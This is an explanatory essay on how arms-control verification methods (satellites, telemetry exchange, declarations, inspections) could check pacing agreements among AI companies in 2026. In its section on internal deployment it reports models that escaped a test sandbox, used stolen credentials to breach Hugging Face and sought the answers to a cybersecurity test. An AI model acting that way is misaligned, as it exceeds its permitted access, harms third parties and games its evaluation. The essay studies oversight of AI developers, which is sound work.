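# Arms-control verification applied to agreements between AI companies

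## Arms-control verification and the promises of AI companies

Arms-control verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to a weapons agreement are keeping it. The United States and the Soviet Union developed most of its methods during the Cold War to check limits on nuclear missiles. The states that banned chemical weapons in the 1990s extended those methods to private industry. In 2026 the leading developers of artificial intelligence began making promises about how they would build their strongest systems, and some of their executives called for the industry to slow down together. The companies are rivals, and each has reason to doubt that the others would hold back. Arms negotiators have dealt with that kind of doubt for more than half a century, and some writers on AI policy have turned to their methods.

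An agreement to hold back is worth little to a party that cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back too. Suppose two companies each promise not to train an AI model above a certain size. Both would rather see the promise kept by all than broken by all. But each does worst if it keeps the promise while the other secretly breaks it, because it may lose customers, staff and a technical lead that it cannot win back. If neither can see what the other is doing, breaking the promise (or never making it) is the safer choice for both.

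Verification weakens the incentive to cheat in two ways. A company that expects its rival to find out has less to gain from cheating, since the rival can respond before the advantage has grown large. A company that can see its rival complying also has less reason to cheat as a precaution. Neither effect requires goodwill, and Washington and Moscow signed their treaties with very little of it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that governments are more likely to agree on rules they can reliably check. Warning signs should appear before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage, and they should be reliable enough that a violation is very unlikely to go undetected.

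Verification differs from monitoring, which is only the collection of evidence, and from enforcement, which is what the parties do once they have concluded that someone broke the rules. A Cold War case illustrates the difference. The monitoring was done by American satellites, which in 1983 photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Verification required the US government to judge what the pictures meant and what the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed, and it concluded that the radar's position and direction broke the treaty. Enforcement took the form of diplomatic pressure, because good evidence and a sound judgement had not been enough to bring the Soviet government back into compliance. It admitted the violation only in 1989. Wasil and colleagues likewise treat enforcement as a separate problem and leave it to later work.

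States have gathered evidence of compliance in three main ways. With national technical means, a state uses its own satellites, sensors and signals collection without entering the other side's territory. The United States, for example, counted Soviet missile silos by satellite. With cooperative measures, a party provides declarations, notifications, displays or data so that others can check its compliance. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia exchanged figures on their missiles and bombers every six months. With on-site inspection, inspectors enter a party's facilities under agreed rules, as American inspectors did at Soviet missile bases under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The methods support one another. Wasil and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images both to check states' declarations about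 their nuclear activities and to decide where to send inspectors.

### What an AI agreement would restrict

A missile treaty limits objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count. An agreement between AI companies would have to cover less familiar things.

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. A company finds those numbers through a training run, in which software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Later training runs can improve an existing model at particular kinds of work. After training, anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

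Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, or the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetical step such as one multiplication. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, according to Wasil and colleagues. Calculation on that scale needs very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. This physical footprint is the main reason proposals for AI agreements often start with compute.

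Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, also use their models internally, whether or not they ever release them. This is called internal deployment. Much of it now involves agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks such as writing software or running experiments with little supervision. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code going into Anthropic's codebase. When AI systems take over a meaningful part of the work of designing and training their successors, researchers call it recursive self-improvement. A model can therefore speed up a company's progress, or cause harm, long before any customer sees it.

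An incident in July 2026 illustrates the second danger. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to get the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a rule covering only released products would not have applied to it. Nolan writes that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

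### What the companies have promised

On 28 July 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face had alarmed the industry, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the first of the year's joint statements. It was more a request than a promise, and more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day.

The signers included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that the companies' staff wanted the US government involved because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.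 According to these experts, the companies want a neutral party that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Some of the experts had in mind a deal like nuclear arms control.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. Two months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because a more capable group of agents, behaving as OpenAI's had, could do catastrophic damage. He set out three steps:

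1. Each frontier AI company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. These embedded evaluators check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Frontier AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
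3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with due regard to how hard compliance would be to verify.

Amodei calls the first step the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable, and compares it to bank regulators sometimes placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. The second step would involve an agreement between companies, and Amodei concedes that some forms of it are legally challenging and would need government support. He also expects coordinated pacing to give the companies more time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. A competitor that is behind may find that less appealing, and would want evidence beyond Anthropic's word that Anthropic was slowing down too.

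By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. One proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

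Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to CNN coverage cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea goes back to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American securities industry polices its own brokers.

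The promise backed by the most companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. (*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they break into systems without authorization. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The signers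 also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The Accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also cast doubt on inspection, which his government would be best placed to require. He told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them.

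Deadlines followed on 3 December, after the companies met with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines and names SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk leads both. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

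Most of these promises are parallel public pledges, not contracts between companies. The July signers spoke as individuals, Anthropic made its commitment on embedded evaluators to the public, and each of the Accord's six signers promised to regulate its own conduct. Verification under an arms treaty gives evidence to the other side, whereas the Accord's four layers give it to the company's own board. Google gains no right to see what OpenAI's auditor found, and OpenAI does not have to explain a bad finding to Google. The regular meetings on standards and the talks about a testing body come closest to making the companies answerable to one another.

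### Four sample provisions

What arms-control methods could check depends on what the companies had agreed. Four sample provisions, none of them in force between companies, stand in for the agreement that does not yet exist:

1. Compute limit: no company carries out a training run above a stated size, measured in FLOP.
2. Waiting period: a company that has a much stronger model waits 60 to 90 days before it lets that model help build the next one.
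3. Pre-release test: no company releases a model that outsiders have not tested.
4. Internal monitoring: a company monitors every AI agent that it deploys internally.

The compute limit comes from proposals for agreements between states, and none of the pledges of 2026 includes one. It is the closest of the four to a classic arms-control limit, since it sets a number that no one may exceed. The parties would still have to agree on what counts as one training run, because a company could train a model in several stages and report each separately.

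Amodei proposed the waiting period as a law, but here it is part of an agreement between companies. A verifier would need to know when the stronger model became available, whether it was "much stronger" than its predecessor, and what the company's staff and agents did with it in the meantime. Outsiders can't observe any of this. A company could also evade the rule while technically complying with it, by calling each new model a small improvement.

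Part of the evidence for the pre-release test is public, because anyone can see that a company has put a model on the market. Verifiers must still establish that outsiders tested the model before its release and that they tested the same model customers received. The rule does not cover models that stay inside the company, such as OpenAI's research prototype.

Internal monitoring fills that gap and resembles the first layer of the Accord, but is stricter. "Monitoring" here means that the company watches its own agents for dangerous behaviour, whereas in arms control it would mean that someone else collects evidence on whether the company does so. The provision is demanding because it covers "every" agent. One unmonitored agent is enough to prove a violation, so an inspector who finds a thousand monitored agents still has not shown that the company complies.

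### From states to companies

Researchers had begun to adapt arms-control verification to AI before the companies made their pledges, but they had governments in mind. Wasil and colleagues reviewed the literature on verification in AI and in older fields such as nuclear security, interviewed specialists informally, and identified ten verification methods. They present the list as a first step, not a complete survey. The methods are meant to expose forbidden training runs, such as those above a FLOP threshold, and forbidden data centres that a state is actively trying to hide.

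| Group | Method | Evidence it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Visible and thermal signs of data centres and chip factories |
| | Whistleblowers | Insiders' reports of undeclared sites or activities |
| | Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster of AI chips |
| | Customs data analysis | Unexplained movements of chips and raw materials |
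| | Financial intelligence | Large payments for AI hardware |
| Access-dependent | Data centre inspections | The size of a site and its compliance with agreed rules |
| | Chip factory inspections | The number and type of chips produced |
| | AI developer inspections | Interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, possibly reviews of code |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | The whereabouts of advanced chips |
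| | Chip-based reporting | Automatic notice that someone is using chips for a forbidden purpose |

Wasil and colleagues group verification methods by whose agreement they require. National technical means need no permission from the suspected state, access-dependent methods need that state to let inspectors in, and hardware-dependent methods need the cooperation of the major chip manufacturers. Arms control divides methods somewhat differently. There, "national technical means" refers to a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection, but Wasil and colleagues also include whistleblowers, customs records and bank reports. They do not give cooperative measures, such as declarations, a separate group. Because nobody could build a warhead that reported its own misuse, the hardware group has no close counterpart in the missile treaties.

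Each group of methods has weaknesses. Measurements of energy use can give an estimate of how much computation a data centre performs, but Wasil and colleagues caution that coarse readings may reveal only large violations. The hardware methods need more research and have no record of use. Wasil and colleagues propose combining methods so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another.

Companies are less able than states to inspect one another, but they are potentially much easier to inspect. A company has no customs service and cannot order a bank to report a rival's payments. It can buy commercial satellite images and may hear from a competitor's former employees, but a government or a third party appointed by the companies would have to provide most of what Wasil and colleagues count as national technical means. A state can refuse inspectors in the name of its sovereignty, and no higher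 authority can simply overrule it. A company has no such standing to refuse inspectors or to demand access to a rival, and its government can pass a law and order it to admit them.

The rules would also differ. Agreements between states can be very broad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes one that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available. The pledges of 2026 mostly concern how a company behaves while it continues building AI. Of the four sample provisions, only the compute limit matches a violation that the ten methods were designed to find. For the other three, the nearest method is the inspection of AI developers, which includes interviews and document audits. Of the ten methods, it also brings an outsider closest to a company's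 trade secrets.

Hardware is the one area where the Accord already includes a company that could help with verification. Chip location tracking and chip-based reporting depend on the firms that design and make the chips, and Nvidia signed the Accord alongside five of its customers and competitors. However, none of the Accord's four layers covers chips, so signing it does not commit Nvidia to helping check how the other companies use them.

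## National technical means (watching from outside)

Until AI companies agree to admit inspectors, each can check its rivals only from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union were in the same position when they began negotiating limits on nuclear missiles in 1969. Neither planned to admit the other's inspectors, but both had been photographing foreign territory from orbit for years. The two agreements they signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972 relied on those satellites and on other intelligence systems for verification.

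One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, limited defences against such missiles, allowing each side two small sites for shooting them down. Article XII of the ABM Treaty set the rules for monitoring compliance, and negotiators reused its wording for decades.

### Article XII, clause by clause

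Paragraph 1 required each side to check compliance with its own "national technical means of verification", within the bounds of international law. It committed each government, in writing, to the view that the other would be watching and was entitled to, but it created no duty to build anything new. A satellite in orbit met the condition about international law because no state owns the outer space above its territory, whereas a spy plane in Soviet airspace, like the American U-2 that a Soviet missile brought down in 1960, would not have.

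Paragraph 2 bars each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, as long as those means operate lawfully under paragraph 1. In its letter submitting the treaty to President Nixon, the Department of State (1972) gave interference with an orbiting satellite as its example of what the clause would prohibit. Soviet forces had tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970, and American officials later had to ask whether developing more of them also counted as interference. In the mid-1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* accused the Soviet Union of jamming American satellites during missile tests. The foundation, a conservative think tank hostile to the agreements, based this charge on unnamed intelligence experts.

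Paragraph 3 prohibits "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Secrecy remained legal unless a party hid something on purpose and this made the treaty harder to verify. The paragraph also exempts "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices", so each side could keep doing under a roof whatever it habitually did there in 1972. The exemption would not have covered a new roof over a launch site. In effect, the parties' practices at signing became the standard for judging later changes.

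To handle disputes, Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides could raise suspicions and volunteer explanations. The Department of State expected one side to ask about something its satellites had observed and the other to supply information that cleared it up.

The treaty does not define "national technical means". According to the Federation of American Scientists, CIA director Richard Helms explained in 1971 that the negotiators deliberately left the term vague to protect intelligence methods and to avoid offending the Soviet government, which was very sensitive about its territorial sovereignty. Helms was sure that the American and Soviet governments both knew what it meant.

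The American agencies had their own reasons to avoid mentioning satellites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, describes how the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the spy satellites, wanted no official admission that they existed. Yet Congress and the public had to believe that someone could check the treaties. In 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed an openly acknowledged satellite system built only for verification, but the proposal was not adopted. Instead, the euphemism "national technical means" gave satellite reconnaissance a protected status in a treaty that never mentions satellites.

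Because the parties had no agreed list of protected methods, either could later deny that a particular kind of evidence was covered. Some American officials saw this risk, and in early 1972 the US delegation planned to put on record that nobody would have to change current operating practices. The Soviet delegation replied that Article XII was adequate as it stood. An NRO officer speculated at the time that without such a statement, Moscow might one day challenge the satellites or the American listening stations in third countries.

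### Limiting what the satellites could count

A silo for an intercontinental missile is large, fixed, and takes months to build. By 1968, American analysts were confident enough in their photographs to declare that no new missile complexes had appeared in the Soviet Union during the past year. Photographs from orbit don't show spare missiles in a warehouse or the number of warheads under a nose cone, so the 1972 negotiators limited silo launchers rather than the missiles themselves. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) criticized this choice.

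This left room for a legal build-up. The Soviet Union replaced its SS-11 missiles (about 69 cubic metres in volume) with SS-19s (about 100 cubic metres). The United States had announced that it would regard such a missile as "heavy", a class under tighter limits, but the Soviet Union had never accepted that definition. The parties had agreed only that silos could not grow by more than 10–15%, and American intelligence did not find that the silos had exceeded that limit.

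Even silos could be ambiguous. In 1973 American satellites found about 150 silos of a new design under construction at Soviet missile fields, in apparent breach of the freeze. Soviet officials said they were building launch control centres, but the silos shared several features with missile launchers, including doors designed to blow away. The US government needed Soviet answers as well as more intelligence to establish what the silos were for, and it did not accept the explanation and close the matter until early 1977.

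Some proposed limits never made it into a treaty. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles with multiple warheads, each of which separates in space and flies to its own target. The NRO's satellites also released several objects in space, because they sent their film back to Earth in capsules. Colonel Lew Allen, quoted in The Space Review, had looked for wording that would ban the warhead tests but allow the capsules. He concluded that nothing an observer could measure, such as weight, drag, propulsion or the time and place of release, was distinctive enough. The 1972 agreements froze the number of launchers but put off the question of multiple warheads, and both sides went on to add warheads to their launchers.

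SALT II, the follow-on treaty of 1979, again limited launchers. It allowed each side 1,200 for missiles with multiple warheads, of which no more than 820 could be land-based. The Reagan administration later proposed a ceiling of 5,000 on the warheads themselves. The Congressional Research Service (1982) listed agreeing on how to count them among the unsolved verification problems.

Throughout the first negotiations, the people who knew the satellites best were the least confident in them. NRO officers wrote of tempering the optimism of colleagues who spoke on their behalf. Satellites would easily spot a new anti-missile site, but an anti-aircraft missile secretly upgraded to shoot down warheads might look the same as before.

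### The telemetry dispute

During a test flight, a missile broadcasts measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. American ships, aircraft, ground stations and satellites recorded the Soviet broadcasts, which could reveal a missile's size and accuracy. SALT II made this evidence much more important because the treaty limited qualities that no photograph could show. For example, each side could test only one new type of intercontinental missile, and had to keep the weight of a single warhead above a fixed share of what an existing missile could lift. If the Soviet Union encrypted its telemetry, the United States would struggle to check compliance with these limits.

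The two sides argued over encryption while they were still drafting the treaty. In December 1978, US Secretary of State Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that the Soviet practice in a test on 29 July would impede verification even under the wording Moscow preferred. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (Vance, 1978) records that Gromyko "did not contradict" this. That same month, the Soviet military encrypted data from a test of the SS-18, its heaviest missile, according to the press report *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*. Washington then warned Moscow that it would treat such a test as a violation once the new treaty applied. Another press report, *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*, described the compromise Gromyko had accepted as ambiguous.

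Under the final text, each side could encrypt telemetry except where encryption impeded verification of the treaty. This rule was hard to apply because only the encrypting side knew what it had hidden. To show that an encrypted signal was needed to check a limit, the United States had to explain what it could not learn by other means.

That problem became acute in the Standing Consultative Commission. Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, described a secret American report on the exchanges. When asked why his side had concealed data from a test of the SS-25, a Soviet commissioner denied that it had and added that neither side was strictly bound by SALT II, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The Soviet side then asked which information the Americans could not pick up. The Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed the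 limits of their collection to Moscow.

*Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, a White House directive from February 1985, reaffirmed that Soviet telemetry encryption had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment since 1982. Despite the encryption, the directive cited convincing evidence from two years of tests that the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type. The Soviet Union did not change its practice, and in 1986 President Reagan abandoned SALT II, giving encrypted telemetry as one of his reasons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The rule against concealment gave the United States grounds to complain, but it could not prove its case without helping the Soviet Union hide its tests better. START I later dealt with this problem through a cooperative measure that required the parties to share nearly all their telemetry.

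### What a company can see of its rivals

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to halt work toward superintelligence copies Article XII almost word for word. Under its Article X, states would use national technical means and would not interfere with each other's or use deliberate concealment. The copied wording works because the parties are still states with intelligence agencies. A company has no such agency, but it can legally learn a surprising amount about other companies.

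Data centres are the closest equivalent to missile silos. Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains a public database of large AI data centres, last updated on 23 November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff find sites through news and satellite images, then use commercial images, permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside the buildings or on the roofs, where analysts can count the units and measure the fans. TechSpot reports that these estimates can be off by up to a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Companies can pay for more detail; the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to private customers.

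If the images suggest that a site uses 100 megawatts, and each advanced chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site can run roughly 70,000 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the site could finish a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 40 days. If the power estimate is off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 20 to 80 days. A rival could conclude that the company was able to break a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within a few months, but not that it had done so, because chips used to answer customers' questions also use power and give off heat.

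Other weaknesses resemble those of the Cold War satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite imagery as highly feasible for detecting construction but unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find. AI companies also often rent computing capacity in buildings that belong to someone else, and a satellite photograph of a building cannot show who is renting the capacity inside.

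Public records fill some of these gaps. Local authorities publish building permits, and often permits for backup generators and applications for grid connections. Publicly traded companies report their spending on equipment, and chip designers report how much of their revenue comes from a few large customers, usually without naming them. A rival can use these records to estimate how many chips a competitor has bought, but not what it does with them. Anyone can also see when a model goes on sale, read what its maker has published about testing it, and draw inferences from the model's behaviour.

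None of this reveals much about work inside the company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint. According to an analysis cited in the paper, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common AI chip. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

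The remaining source of information is people. Many staff at frontier AI companies have worked for more than one of them; Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Someone who has just left a rival knows whether it monitors its agents and when it began using its newest model. But this knowledge soon goes out of date, and a former employee may hold a grudge against the old company or own a large block of its shares. Whistleblowers still inside a company have more recent evidence. Scher puts them first among ways to find covert projects, and cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward programme as a model. The programme pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

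### Spying is for states

The United States broke no treaty when it intercepted Soviet telemetry. International law largely tolerates espionage between states. Governments punish the spies they catch under their own criminal law, but no general treaty prohibits spying. Article XII therefore formally protected something both sides were already doing and neither could challenge in court. A company that intercepted a rival's internal data, by contrast, would be committing a crime.

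In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows a company to sue anyone who acquires its secrets by "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. The most natural way to check on a rival is to hire its engineers and ask them, but this can count as persuading them to break that duty. The hiring itself is often legal, and California, where most of the companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. But the engineers still owe their former employer confidentiality. After Uber hired a leading engineer from Waymo, Google's self-driving car business, Waymo alleged that the engineer had taken thousands of files. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million.

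The 2016 act also provides that reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by studying it, is not in itself an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Someone who buys a machine may generally take it apart. But most frontier models run on their makers' computers, and customers reach them over the internet after accepting terms of service. Those terms typically forbid reverse engineering and the use of a model's outputs to build a competing one. A rival that probes the model anyway may comply with trade-secret law but still breach its contract. If the maker closes the rival's account and the rival returns under a false name, it may also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers unauthorized access to computers.

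Photographing a company's site from the air can be unlawful. In 1969 an unknown client hired two photographers to fly over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas, before the roof was on. DuPont argued that an expert could work out its secret process for making methanol from the pictures. The following year a federal appeals court held that the flight could be an improper means of discovering the secret, although the photographers had not trespassed or broken any aviation rule (*E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher*). Ordinary satellite pictures of a finished data centre carry much less legal risk, since they show little that isn't visible from the street or recorded in a building permit. Still, trade-secret law, at least in this case, protected the company being photographed, whereas Article XII protects the party doing the observing.

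The 2016 act protects an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. Breaking a promise to another company is not ordinarily a violation, though there would be one if a government had written the promise into law, or if the company had misled its investors about keeping it. The act does not protect disclosures to a competitor. If an Anthropic engineer told OpenAI that Anthropic had cut a waiting period short, the engineer would be unprotected and OpenAI would be taking a risk by listening. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes much further than existing law. It would void any contract term that limits protected disclosures, forbid retaliation and offer informants asylum, because its drafters do not expect national technical means to detect every dangerous violation.

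### Non-interference and non-concealment between companies

A version of Article XII for AI companies might read:

*Each company may use any lawful means to observe whether the others are keeping this agreement, and no company will use contract terms, technical barriers or legal threats to obstruct such observation. No company will deliberately conceal facilities, training runs, models or agents in a way that impedes verification of this agreement. These duties do not require changes to security or product practices already in place at signing.*

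The first sentence would do more than the ABM Treaty provision it is based on. The United States did not need Soviet permission to photograph silos, but a company does need a rival's permission to probe its model or question its former staff. The rival can make some of these forbidden methods lawful by waiving its terms of service and releasing people from their duty of secrecy for this purpose alone. It can't waive the rights of third parties, such as customers whose data sits on the same machines or the landlord of a rented data centre. Antitrust law also restricts what competitors may tell one another.

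An AI agreement that copied the exemption for existing practices would have the same weakness. Data centre developers sometimes apply for permits through subsidiaries with unrelated names so that landowners and competitors do not learn who is building. A company that did this before signing could continue, even though the practice hides the kind of facility a compute limit is meant to cover. Companies drafting such a clause would be wise to list the exceptions individually.

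Hiding a model's raw reasoning is a harder test, because most of the industry would defend the practice. Many current models write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. When OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, it showed customers a summary and withheld the raw text. One reason it gave was competitive advantage, since a rival could use the text to train its own model. The hiding is certainly deliberate, but whether it impedes verification depends on what the companies have promised. Customers can't learn from a product's raw reasoning how much compute went into the product, when its maker began using it internally, or whether anyone monitors the agents inside the company, so the practice would be allowed under those three sample provisions. It could matter somewhat for the pre-release test, because raw reasoning might help outsiders judge whether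 the model on sale is the one that the testers saw.

A rival making that argument would have to explain what it hoped to find in the text and why the published summary was not enough, which would reveal how it studies its competitors' models. OpenAI would have good reason to suspect that the rival wanted the text for training. This is the telemetry dispute again, but harder, because an AI company could put a competitor's raw reasoning to immediate commercial use, whereas the United States did not want Soviet telemetry in order to build Soviet missiles. The sensible solution is to give the text to the testers but not to the rival, though that goes beyond watching from outside.

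### What outside observation can check

Of the four sample provisions, the compute limit is best suited to national technical means. If only an enormous new site could reach the limit, satellites and permits would probably reveal the site during construction, which takes less than two years for the largest data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If existing data centres could exceed the limit, outside observers could establish only that every party had the capacity to cheat, and would need evidence from inside the companies to learn whether any had cheated.

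Outside observation offers very little evidence about whether a company is keeping to the waiting period, because a company that uses its new model to work on the next one is only giving existing chips a different task. A suspiciously quick successor might prompt questions, but its release date does not show when the work began or which model did it. The realistic sources are current and former employees, and relying on them raises legal difficulties.

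Rivals may need only a few phone calls to outside testers to catch a company that skips the pre-release test and sells a model none of the testers has heard of. Rivals can't tell whether a test that did take place was thorough, or whether the company altered the model afterwards.

Outsiders cannot see a company's internal monitoring unless it fails badly. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's runaway models in July 2026 because the models had broken into its systems, and by then the harm had begun. Earlier evidence would have to come from an employee with access to the relevant logs.

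## Cooperative transparency measures

START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, settled the dispute over telemetry by making the missile's owner do most of the work. With a few exceptions, each side had to broadcast its flight-test data unencrypted, then hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The United States therefore no longer had to reveal what its listening posts had missed. Telemetry exchange is a cooperative measure, meaning that the party being monitored does something to make itself easier to check. It doesn't require anyone to enter that party's facilities, but it works only as long as that party complies.

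### How states made themselves easier to check

Some cooperative measures make weapons visible to satellites. Satellites cannot photograph a bomber inside a hangar, so START I allowed each side to name one of the other's air bases and request that the bombers there be moved into the open. The other side had only hours to comply, which left little time to rearrange its fleet, and the requesting side counted the aircraft with its own satellites.

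Under New START, the parties exchanged figures every six months to update a shared database. The database listed the numbers, types and locations of the items that the treaty limited, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021). According to a US State Department presentation on the treaty, every long-range missile and heavy bomber also received a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Identifiers helped inspectors detect whether a party was showing the same missile at two bases or swapping an undeclared missile for a declared one. Inspectors could check whether a missile's number was in the database and assigned to the base they were visiting.

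Between updates, notifications kept the database current. The US State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty* lists some of the notifications that START I required. A party had to report a missile or bomber lost by accident or damaged beyond repair, and even a change in the make-up of a train carrying test launchers. The annex also restricts the release of this information, because the parties can share information with each other without making it public. After the first exchange under New START, Kristensen reported in *New START Data Exchange* that American officials had still not decided how detailed the public totals would be.

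These measures continued after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* records that both countries published updated figures on 1 March and kept exchanging notifications. A year later Russia declared the treaty suspended and, as the US State Department (2025) reported to Congress, stopped providing notifications, data updates and telemetry. The United States then withheld its own. It had little choice about telemetry, because New START required the parties to agree each year on how many launches to cover, and Russia refused to meet for that purpose (US State Department, 2023). American satellites kept working, but analysts no longer had up-to-date lists to compare with the images.

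### Correct and complete

A declaration is a party's formal statement of what it holds or does. It is incorrect if something in it is false, as when a company reports a training run at half its true size, and incomplete if it leaves something out, as when the company omits the run altogether.

Omissions are usually harder to detect, because inspectors cannot tell from the declaration where to look. For two decades the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, concentrated on checking that declared material was where states said it was. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly. The IAEA then sought wider powers to look for undeclared activities.

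A false declaration can still be useful if it makes a specific claim that inspectors can check. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel, on one occasion. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The samples could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had, but they were enough to discredit the declaration. Before the declaration, other governments had only a general suspicion, which North Korea could simply deny.

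A party that falsely claims to have declared a complete list risks being caught, because its rivals need to find only one omission. It must also keep every later declaration, purchase and electricity bill consistent with the false list. Failure to find an omission is weak evidence that the list is complete unless the rivals had a good chance of finding one.

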